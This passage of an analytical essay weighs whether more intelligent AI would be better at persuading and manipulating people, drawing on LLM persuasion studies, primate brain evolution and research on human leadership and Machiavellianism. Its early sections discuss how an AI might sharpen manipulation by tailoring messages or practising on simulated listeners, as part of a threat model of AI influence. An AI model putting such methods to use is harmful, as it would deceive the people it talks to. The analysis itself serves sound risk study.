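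More recent models have done well on harder material. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and tested the models only on results released after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. The model's mean squared error was 39% lower than the simple guess's, which would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between predicted and actual effects.

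Vivalt also found that more capable models tended to predict better, although the biggest difference was between the oldest model, GPT-5.1, and the rest. This is some of the most direct evidence that general intelligence improves the prediction half of persuasion. But the studies measured the effects of economic interventions, such as a change in a shop's prices, whereas most persuaders can use only words.

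Predictions are less accurate in some of the areas where a manipulator would most need them. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

Behaviour can also be harder to predict than opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models, all outdated by late 2026, to simulate 59,508 real participants in a 62-country experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the regressions' error, and were worst for how much people would actually do for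 the environment. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, which suggests that the model partly inferred what people would do from what they would say.

An AI trying to influence a government or a company would often need to persuade a group. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments in which people decided either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated effects matched the direction of the human effects in five of six comparisons. That might be enough to choose between two ways of persuading a committee, but it gives little idea of how much better one would work.

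### Whether it helps to know the person

Choosing the best message for each listener, instead of the best on average, helps only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose the average effects of the messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each person's response to a message varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. An AI that chooses among 100 messages by predicting only their average effects, with a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual effects, gains 3.0 points. If it predicted individual responses equally well, the standard deviation would be √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 points, and the gain would be 3.4 points, only 0.4 more. If individual responses varied by 4 points instead of 1, predicting them would more than double the 3.0-point gain.

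Predicting which messages suit which people is harder than predicting which work best overall. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Tailoring a message relies on such interactions.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of ending in closer agreement with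 their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

These figures compare GPT-4 with humans. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers corrected a calculation error in September 2026. The corrected estimate is that the personal information raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 128% rise, so the study does not establish whether personalisation helped.

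Larger experiments suggest the benefit of personalisation is small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods of personalising messages, including telling the model what the participant already thought about the issue and why. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of their studies. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4's tailored political messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025).

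Some results are more favourable to tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an AI that misjudges its listener may do better with a generic appeal.

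Most of these experiments gave the AI only a thin profile of each person, perhaps a few demographic facts or a personality score. An assistant that someone has confided in for two years would know far more. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study in which Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That accuracy is impressive, but it concerns what people think now rather than what would change their minds. The small effects found so far are good evidence about persuasion based on thin profiles, but much weaker evidence about persuasion by an AI that knows someone well.

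### Practice and feedback

An AI could also raise r through practice, but learning from real people requires a lot of them, because attitudes usually differ between people far more than any one message changes them. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, and one message shifts the average answer 1 point more than another. An experiment would need about 10,000 listeners for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recording people's attitudes beforehand reduces the number, but it often remains in the thousands.

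Companies that run popular chatbots could get feedback more cheaply by searching their records for conversations in which a user states an opinion, hears a counterargument and says that it was convincing. Online shops learn within minutes whether a pitch led to a sale. But easily measured reactions can mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy during conversations about charity but did not consistently change their donations. A chatbot trained to win trust in those conversations might not have raised more money.

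Long-term social success provides much less to learn from. A politician may spend ten years building alliances and then lose an election because of a recession. Those years involve thousands of decisions but produce only one result, which reveals little about which decisions mattered. An AI cannot go through ten thousand political careers to learn which choices lead to success.

Great politicians face the same shortage of feedback and still become very skilled, presumably by watching others, reasoning about what they see, and drawing on evolved talents. A model trained on a large share of human writing has far more examples than any of them, though less first-hand experience. Scarce feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could far surpass the best humans through trial and error, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could match them.

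Simulated listeners would allow unlimited practice. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train persuaders on listeners that were also language models. To check the simulation, they asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the ratings suggested that the listener's views shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But a listener can respond reasonably without responding as a real person would, and the reviewers were rating the listener's shifts rather than being persuaded themselves. The trained persuaders also succeeded against other language models, but those may have similar weaknesses.

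Practice of this kind teaches an AI to predict the simulation. Even if it learns to do so perfectly, when the simulated responses have a correlation of only 0.3 with those of real people, r for real people is still 0.3. Rehearsing a million messages in the earlier example then gains 2.9 points instead of 9.7. Current simulations are also biased. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports that language models often give less varied and more sycophantic answers than people do. An AI that practised on listeners who were eager to agree would learn little about persuading stubborn ones.

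Better data can improve the simulation. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before this training. But as Li and Ji found, more realistic answers do not guarantee better predictions of what will change people's minds. The training data also came from experiments that social scientists had already run and shared, and it is hard to see where comparable data on friendships or political careers would come from.

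## What primate evolution says about intelligence and manipulation

Great persuaders probably owe part of their skill to evolved talents. Several researchers have argued that humans became intelligent because they had to deal with one another. If so, social skill and general intelligence at the species level have been linked from the start. Most of the evidence comes from comparing monkeys, apes and humans.

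### Social life as a cause of intelligence

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) noted that apes reason impressively in laboratories, yet the wild gorillas he watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. Wild chimpanzees catch termites with probes, but they learn the technique by copying others or by trial and error, which takes little reasoning. Humphrey concluded that the hardest problems in an ape's life come from other apes. An animal in a group benefits from keeping the group together but also from outmanoeuvring the other members, who react to whatever it does. He compared this to chess, where a player has to think through the possible replies to each move.

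Humphrey also described an evolutionary "ratchet". If cleverer animals do better socially and leave more offspring, the next generation has cleverer rivals, which makes cleverness even more useful. He expected the process to stop when settling social disputes took more time than the animals could spare from finding food. He thought essentially the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science.

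Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this idea the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis in a 1988 book. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, explains that the name covers friendship, alliances and making up after a fight as well as deception, since all of them can benefit an animal or its relatives. His example of deception is a young monkey who sees an adult eating something good and screams. The youngster's high-ranking mother rushes over and drives away the adult, who leaves the food behind.

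Byrne thinks most such tricks require less insight than they seem to. A monkey that once screamed in real distress and ended up with a meal could learn to scream again. It would have to remember who outranks whom and learn from very few lucky accidents, but would not have to work out what its mother believed.

### Brain size, group size and deception

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is a version of the idea that is easier to test. It holds that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning, limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of, so species that needed to live in larger groups had to evolve a larger neocortex. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar found that relative neocortex size was related to group size but not to measures of the animals' ecology.

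Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the details. He divided the volume of the neocortex by the volume of the rest of the brain to get a ratio, C, and compared it with the average group size, N, in 36 genera (sets of closely related species). The best-fitting line was

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

Across primate species, the ratio of neocortex volume to the volume of the rest of the brain accounted for 76% of the variation in group size on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of about 0.87. A doubling of the ratio corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in group size. The human ratio of 4.1 gives a predicted group size of 148, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. This prediction is the origin of "Dunbar's number". Dunbar acknowledged that he was extrapolating, since the human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other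 primate.

Deception is a more direct measure of manipulation than the ability to keep track of many companions. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) used primatologists' field records of deception to compare 18 species, adjusting for how much time researchers had spent observing each one. Members of species with a larger neocortex deceived one another more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

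The University of St Andrews' press release *Monkeying around* described this as the first evidence that larger brains directly improve social skill. But the records show how often animals deceived each other, which is not quite the same as how good they were at it. Observers may also notice more tricks in species they already consider clever, and adjusting for observation time would not correct for that. Still, this is the closest the primate evidence comes to supporting the claim that more intelligence brings more manipulation.

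### The dispute over diet

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the social explanation in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, using data on more than 140 species. They found that diet predicted brain size but group size and mating system did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. The analysis controlled for body size and for shared ancestry, because counting closely related species as independent examples can exaggerate a pattern. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that fruit takes more thought to find, because it is scattered and seasonal, and also supplies the energy that a large brain needs.

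Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, replies that diet and group size are compatible explanations. On his account, some species needed larger groups, larger groups required larger brains, and larger brains required better food. Diet would then predict brain size because it limits how big a brain an animal can sustain, even if group living was the reason for the growth. Dunbar's reanalysis, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, supports this account (summarised in AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution*, 2026). It links brain growth to living in large groups as a defence against predators, and finds that significant growth was possible only in species that began eating more fruit.

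Dunbar's account is plausible, but data on living species can't easily establish which change caused which. The results also depend heavily on how researchers analyze the data. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) varied which other factors they included, and the p-value for the number of males in a group ranged from 0.039 to 0.780. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The link between fruit and brain size stopped being significant when they used a larger dataset.

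Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure brain size differently. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality consistently correlated with absolute brain and neocortex size, while diet correlated with brain size relative to body size. Byrne considers absolute size a better guide to computing power, because relative size mainly shows how much of a species' energy its brain needs.

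Dunbar's more recent figures are weaker than the 76% from 1992. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, relative neocortex size accounts for only about 10% of the variation in group size under ordinary regression. He reports 75% with another way of fitting the line, but changing the line does not make group size easier to predict from the same data. Absolute neocortex volume accounts for 49%, though without adjustment for shared ancestry.

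Other researchers have found evidence for both explanations. *Why big brains?* reports that diet appeared in all the best-fitting models for primates, and that two measures of sociality also had some support. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Social life probably contributed to the growth of primate brains, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak.

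### Children and apes

Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, so some researchers have tested animals directly. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes the best-known study, in which Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving the physical world, but much better than both kinds of ape on social problems.

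If humans simply had more of one general ability, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of problem. Herrmann and colleagues instead proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special social skills for learning from others and working with them. Children can use these skills to learn what their society already knows, including how to deal with the physical world. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who counts sharing goals and plans with a partner among such skills. These skills help people cooperate, but a con artist can also use them to deceive.

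The children's lead may not be entirely innate. Humans ran the tests, which could have made the social problems easier for the children. In *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, Richard Moore (2025) discusses Kliesch's proposal that human babies become so attentive to people because they can't move around by themselves. A young chimpanzee can explore, while a baby has little to do but watch its carers.

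Later studies also raise doubts about what the tests measure. Ravens did about as well as great apes on both kinds of problem despite having much smaller brains, and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports a similar result for monkeys. Either brain size matters less than the social brain hypothesis assumes, or the tests miss some of the abilities that large brains provide.

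Even so, the results for the children suggest that physical and social abilities need not develop together. A toddler can understand people far better than a chimpanzee does while being no better with objects. A machine might have the reverse profile, a possibility Bostrom allows for an early seed AI.

### Whether intelligence and manipulation share machinery

The primate evidence best supports the claim about AI if the same brain systems handle social and non-social problems, because improving those systems would then improve both kinds of problem-solving. There is some evidence that they do. Lefebvre (2012) describes attempts to combine many measures of primate cognition, including counts of deception, tool use and innovation, into a single framework based on general intelligence. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran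 orangutans with Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. In zoos, where both species lived in similar conditions, the Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems. The researchers suggest that evolving to learn from others also makes a species better at learning alone.

However, even if intelligence evolved for social life, more intelligence might not bring more social skill. Fire brigades choose strong recruits because the job demands strength, but a champion weightlifter would still have to learn how to put out a fire. Similarly, social demands may have favoured intelligent primates even if intelligence alone wasn't enough to meet them.

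The claim that greater general intelligence would make AI better at manipulation may be stronger if primates did not evolve larger brains for social reasons. If they evolved larger brains to find fruit, and the species with larger brains also became better at deceiving each other, then intelligence that evolved for a non-social purpose brought manipulation with it. That is much closer to what people fear from a machine trained to write code. DeCasien considers it possible that humans first evolved large brains for technological innovation and only later used them for social interaction.

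Byrne's work on great apes suggests that technical skill may have helped to produce social understanding. Great apes show some grasp of what others know or intend, but many monkeys that live in larger groups show no sign of it. Apes differ from these monkeys in their skill at obtaining and preparing food, which can require long sequences of two-handed actions. Byrne argues that apes learn these sequences by working out how another animal's behaviour is organised, and that the same ability lets them make sense of social behaviour. But these apes also spent years among other apes, so their technical skill developed alongside social practice.

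### How much headroom evolution has left

The same history gives a reason to think it will be harder for machines to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics. Our ancestors gained nothing from proving theorems, so there is little reason to think human brains are close to the best possible at it. Persuasion probably helped them win allies and mates, and natural selection had a very long time to improve it. There may therefore be less room to improve on the best human persuaders than on the best mathematicians.

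Listeners evolved as well. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, describes communication as an arms race between senders and receivers of signals. If most alarm calls were false, monkeys that ignored them would do better, and the calls would stop working. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* concludes from a mathematical model that cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, but that deception lasts only if it becomes less effective as it spreads.

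Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, note that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication and attribute this to similar opposing pressures. Humans also have defences against deception, including epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people use to judge whether to believe a speaker and a claim.

These defences don't have to be equally strong in every situation. A monkey that ignores a real alarm may be eaten, while one that flees from a false alarm loses only a little time and perhaps some food. Monkeys therefore do better to believe alarms, even if many are false. People face a similar choice when a caller says someone is emptying their bank account, and a manipulator can do well by looking for situations where disbelief seems dangerous.

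The headroom argument is a fairly good reason to expect superhuman mathematics before superhuman persuasion, but a weaker reason to think that human persuaders are near the limit. Natural selection stops improving an ability when the drawbacks of further gains outweigh the benefits. Cheetahs, for example, evolved to run fast but are still slower than Cegłowski's motorcycle. Human brains have to run on the food that people can find, and Humphrey's ratchet stops when arguing takes up too much of the day, but neither limit applies to an AI in a data centre.

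An AI could also improve within months, while human brains would stay much the same. Our defences against manipulation evolved to deal with other humans, mostly neighbours who would suffer if they were caught lying, and might work badly against a very different persuader. But an AI that learned to persuade from human writing would use many methods that people have already learned to distrust, and people can learn new defences much faster than they can evolve them.

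### From primates to machines

Trends across primates are a poor guide even to human group size. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated Dunbar's extrapolation with newer data and methods that allow for shared ancestry. Their preferred model, based on 71 species, predicted an average human group of 69, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 292. Across all the models in their main analysis, the intervals ranged from 2 to 520. Dunbar objects that their type of regression makes the trend look too shallow, and points out that their intervals still rule out groups of thousands. But data that leave this much doubt about another primate are very weak evidence of how manipulative a far more intelligent machine would be, especially since a machine has no neocortex to compare.

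Larger brains also came with other changes that might explain some of the difference in social skill. Humphrey notes that humans depend on adults for longer than any other primate and live among more overlapping generations, so they have both larger brains and many more years of practice with people. Comparisons between species cannot fully separate these two factors. A company could vary them separately in machines, by building a highly intelligent machine with almost no social experience or by giving a modestly intelligent one millions of conversations.

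Finally, the deception records concern animals deceiving members of their own species. Humphrey thought social animals tend to identify with their partners and partly adopt their goals, which presumably helps them understand each other. An AI would be trying to influence a very different kind of creature. Cegłowski's story of Hawking and the cat suggests that this difference could be a serious obstacle, but it isn't always one. A hunter can lure ducks with a duck call without thinking like a duck, because ducks respond predictably to certain sounds and hunters have learned which ones work.

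## Whether more intelligent people have more social influence

Comparing more and less intelligent people avoids some of the problems of comparing species, because all people have the same kind of brain and grow up talking to one another. Psychologists have measured how closely people's intelligence correlates with how well they lead groups, sell, negotiate and read emotions, and have studied leadership the most. But leaders also have to plan and make decisions, so success at leading is only a rough guide to skill at influencing people.

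### Intelligence and leadership

Judge, Colbert and Ilies published the best-known analysis of intelligence and leadership in 2004, combining 151 samples from earlier research. Nearly 95% of the studies measured intelligence with written tests, according to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21 after correcting for measurement error, and 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction.

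Range restriction occurs when a sample covers only part of the range that researchers care about. Companies rarely promote people who struggle with reading and arithmetic, so managers' IQs are closer together than those of people in general. The remaining differences in intelligence are small, and differences in confidence, experience and luck easily hide their effect. The usual correction estimates the correlation in the whole population:

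corrected r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the standard deviation of IQ in the population divided by that in the sample. Going from 0.21 to 0.27 requires a u of about 1.3. The formula assumes that the linear relation in the sample, and the amount of scatter around it, also hold outside the sample.

Researchers can also overcorrect. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* describes how Sackett and colleagues criticised the corrections behind many findings about job performance in 2022. HumRRO's article of the same title reports that when they reanalysed the evidence, structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, predicted performance better than cognitive ability did. The critique was not specifically about leadership, but it is a reason to suspect that 0.27 may be too high.

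Even a correlation of 0.27 is weak. People with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, would on average be 0.27 × 3, or about 0.8, standard deviations above average in leadership. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ that high, but about one in five people in the general population would be a better leader than the average person with an IQ of 145. About a fifth of people with an IQ that high would be below-average leaders.

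By the same calculation, someone three standard deviations above average in leadership would have an expected IQ of only about 112. The most successful leaders would therefore rarely be the cleverest people, even if intelligence helped them. This weakens Patel's argument, which relies on the fact that the people with the most abstract ability do not hold the most power.

In an earlier analysis, Judge and other colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between leadership and extraversion, a personality trait that includes sociability, energy and assertiveness. That is slightly higher than the correlation for intelligence. Judge thought extraversion partly explained the charisma of Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan. But each trait by itself accounts for little of the variation in leadership, about 10% for extraversion and about 7% for intelligence.

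Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed than to their scores on intelligence tests. Seeming clever may help people win followers, or people may assume that whoever is in charge is clever. The benefit of intelligence also depended on how stressed leaders were and how much they told others what to do. This fits the idea that intelligence helps leaders only if they are calm enough to think of a good plan and then get people to carry it out.

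### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

A weak average correlation could hide a pattern in which influence rises with intelligence and then falls. In 1985 Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies genius and leadership, published four models of how intelligence affects a person's influence in a group. He summarises them in *Abstracts 1-199*.

The simplest model assumes that people accept influence from anyone more intelligent than they are. Someone of average IQ can then influence 50% of the group, someone one standard deviation above average can influence 84%, and someone two standard deviations above can influence 98%. In this model, more intelligence always adds influence, but it adds little above an IQ of about 120, because few people are more intelligent than that.

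Simonton then considered whether followers could understand the leader. Let z be the leader's IQ in standard deviations above the group average, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group with a lower IQ than the leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone at most about one standard deviation cleverer than themselves. The share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can still understand is therefore

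Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)

This share is largest at z = 0.5, which is an IQ of 108 on Simonton's scale (standard deviation 16).

But a leader with an IQ of 108 faces criticism from the many group members who are cleverer still. Their share of the group is 1 − Φ(z), and Simonton's next model subtracts it:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Influence peaks where the slope of this expression is zero. The slope of Φ at any point is the height of the bell curve there, written φ, so the peak is where 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1). Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), dividing both sides by φ(z) gives 2 = e^(z − 0.5), and therefore

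z = ln 2 + 0.5 ≈ 1.2

The ideal leader would have an IQ of about 119 in a group with an average of 100. These are the model's values for leaders of different intelligence:

| Leader's IQ, in standard deviations above the group average | Can understand the leader | Can criticise the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
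| 2 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1 |

Simonton's most general model allows for differences between groups. A group of physicists would want a cleverer leader than a youth gang would, but the model predicts that each leader would be between 8 and 20 IQ points above the group's average. The gap is larger when members mainly want to get a task done than when they mainly want someone to look after their feelings.

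Taken literally, these later models imply that a machine far more intelligent than everyone else would have no influence at all, but this assumes that the leader can't or won't simplify the message. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain that simplifying might seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to more intelligent ones. If a leader could simplify the message and everyone accepted it, comprehension would no longer limit influence, which would keep rising with intelligence, as in the simplest model.

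An AI could avoid much of the penalty by explaining the same plan differently to a child and to an economist in separate conversations, if it knew how much each understood.

Without the penalty, the expression for influence becomes 2Φ(z) − 1, which is already 99.7% for a leader three standard deviations above the group. A superintelligent machine could gain almost nothing more, but only because influence in the model depends on how many people the leader is cleverer than, not on how much cleverer the leader is. The model leaves out the possibility that a machine already cleverer than everyone could win more influence by solving more of their problems.

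### Testing the model on managers

Antonakis and colleagues were the first to directly test Simonton's prediction. They studied 379 mid-level managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and obtained IQ scores for 171 of them with a 12-minute test. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how the managers behaved as leaders. The analysis controlled for personality, age, sex, company, country and year.

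On eight of ten measures of good leadership, ratings rose with IQ, levelled off at about 120 and then fell. The difference between this peak and the predicted one of 124 was small enough to be due to chance. IQ did not significantly predict the measures of bad leadership. Adding IQ to the analysis as a straight line explained about another 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and letting the line curve explained a further 3.4%. Earlier studies that looked only for straight lines may therefore have missed part of the relation.

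However, the evidence for the fall at the top is thin. The managers' average IQ was about 111, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 had an IQ above 130. The researchers also assumed that the followers' average IQ was about 106 instead of measuring it, so they could not check whether cleverer groups prefer cleverer leaders. The theory is also flexible about where the peak should be, and would have predicted a peak of around 115 for managers who mainly looked after people's feelings.

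Antonakis and colleagues stress that they measured how people saw the managers, which may differ from how well the managers did their jobs. For US presidents, they cite a correlation of 0.55 between estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of performance. Yet the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. Antonakis and colleagues quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Intelligence may therefore be more useful for governing than for getting elected.

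The correlation of 0.55 may be misleading, because historians might rate a president more highly for seeming clever. When Simonton gave students the few facts that best predict historians' ratings, including the president's intelligence, without naming the president, their ratings closely matched the historians'. Simonton also re-examined Catharine Cox's estimates of the intelligence of eminent historical figures. He found that the creators had been more intelligent than the leaders, and that the apparent link between intelligence and eminence came from unreliable data and the way Cox sampled different periods.

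Chief executives might be an exception to the fall in influence at high IQs. Antonakis and colleagues cite research by Wai and Rindermann suggesting that people in the top 1% of general intelligence are overrepresented among the heads of Fortune 500 companies. Chief executives deal mostly with strategy and other senior managers, so Simonton's theory would predict a higher ideal IQ for them. But intelligence could also help people become chief executives by helping them pass exams, earn degrees and make good decisions, without making them more persuasive.

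### Charm, sales and negotiation

Selling is closer to pure persuasion than leadership is, and its link with intelligence seems to be weaker. In a meta-analysis of sales performance, Vinchur and colleagues found that general cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople, but only 0.04 with actual sales. Perhaps the more intelligent salespeople were more useful in other ways, or their intelligence simply impressed their supervisors.

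Sales also depend on the product, the territory and the economy, which makes any effect of intelligence harder to detect. But these factors cannot fully explain the result, because achievement, a personality trait related to ambition and hard work, correlated 0.41 with actual sales, and potency, an aspect of extraversion, correlated 0.26. We would expect this if Gietelink Oldenziel is right that salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

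Intelligence seems more useful in negotiation. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the available studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits helped to predict how negotiations turned out. Researchers had long believed that differences between people had little effect on the results. Part of negotiating is finding trades that suit both sides, which a clever person can do without charm. For example, if a recruiter cares most about the starting date and a candidate cares most about pay, someone has to notice that they would both benefit from an early start in return for a higher salary.

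However, *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel et al., 2018) found no relation between general mental ability and how well people did when they negotiated as employee and recruiter. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals that were worth more to the two sides combined. The other person also did better, which we would not expect if they were using the skill to exploit people. A single study should not outweigh a meta-analysis, but this one suggests that intelligence helps more in some negotiations than in others.

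Charisma may depend more on quick thinking than on IQ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies in which William von Hippel and colleagues asked a total of 417 people to answer 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. The participants' friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. Faster people seemed more charismatic, even after the researchers took IQ and personality into account. Von Hippel had expected IQ to matter more than speed, but it mattered less.

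Rating friends as "quick-witted" is close to rating their mental speed, so part of the result may be true almost by definition. Mental speed also did not predict how well people handled conflict or interpreted others' feelings. A machine could easily find witty replies faster than any person, but this study gives no reason to think that speed would help it understand the person it is talking to.

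### The inclination to manipulate and the skill

Many people imagine a master manipulator as highly intelligent. Psychologists have mostly tested this idea by comparing intelligence with Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves a willingness to manipulate others and put results before principles. They usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with cynical or calculating statements. The trait concerns differences between people, unlike Byrne and Whiten's Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which is about why primates evolved large brains.

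O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants to examine how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, together called the dark triad. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. The results supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that intelligent people tend to be more exploitative, nor the opposite idea, that people of lower intelligence turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed in other ways.

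Michels, in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached much the same conclusion from 143 studies. Most of these concerned psychopathy, and only 15 of the results were for Machiavellianism. The main exception was a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial type of psychopathy.

These near-zero correlations concern people's inclination to manipulate others, not their skill at it. Someone may admit to lying for personal gain and still be a terrible liar. Michels notes that there is no convincing evidence that people who score highly for Machiavellianism plan their behaviour carefully. A skilled manipulator might also choose innocent answers on the questionnaire. The studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether intelligent people are better at manipulation when they attempt it.

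People who are more willing to manipulate others may understand them less well. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, found a correlation of −0.29 between Machiavellianism, which includes a willingness to manipulate others, and emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. When emotional intelligence was measured by tests with right and wrong answers, the correlation was −0.31. One possible explanation is that people who are good at recognising others' feelings also tend to care about them.

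A few people have both the inclination and the skill to manipulate others. In *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* (2020), Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues asked 198 people in Germany and 223 in China to look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best described each person's state of mind. Participants also reported how well they could manipulate others' emotions, for instance by making them feel guilty.

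Among German women, the link between Machiavellianism and manipulation was strongest in those who did well on the eye test. German men showed a similar pattern for psychopathy, but the researchers found no such effect in men or women in China. Since they tested several traits in four groups and relied on people to report their own manipulation, this is weak evidence that reading emotions makes a willing manipulator more dangerous.

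### Social ability without a high IQ

Questionnaires about social skill can be poor substitutes for tests of it. Miao and colleagues cite research in which people's scores on tests of emotional intelligence had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.23 with how they described their own emotional intelligence. People who think they are good with emotions are therefore often wrong. People with higher IQs tend to be somewhat better at working out what others feel, but there are many exceptions, since the correlation between IQ and scores on these tests is usually only around 0.3.

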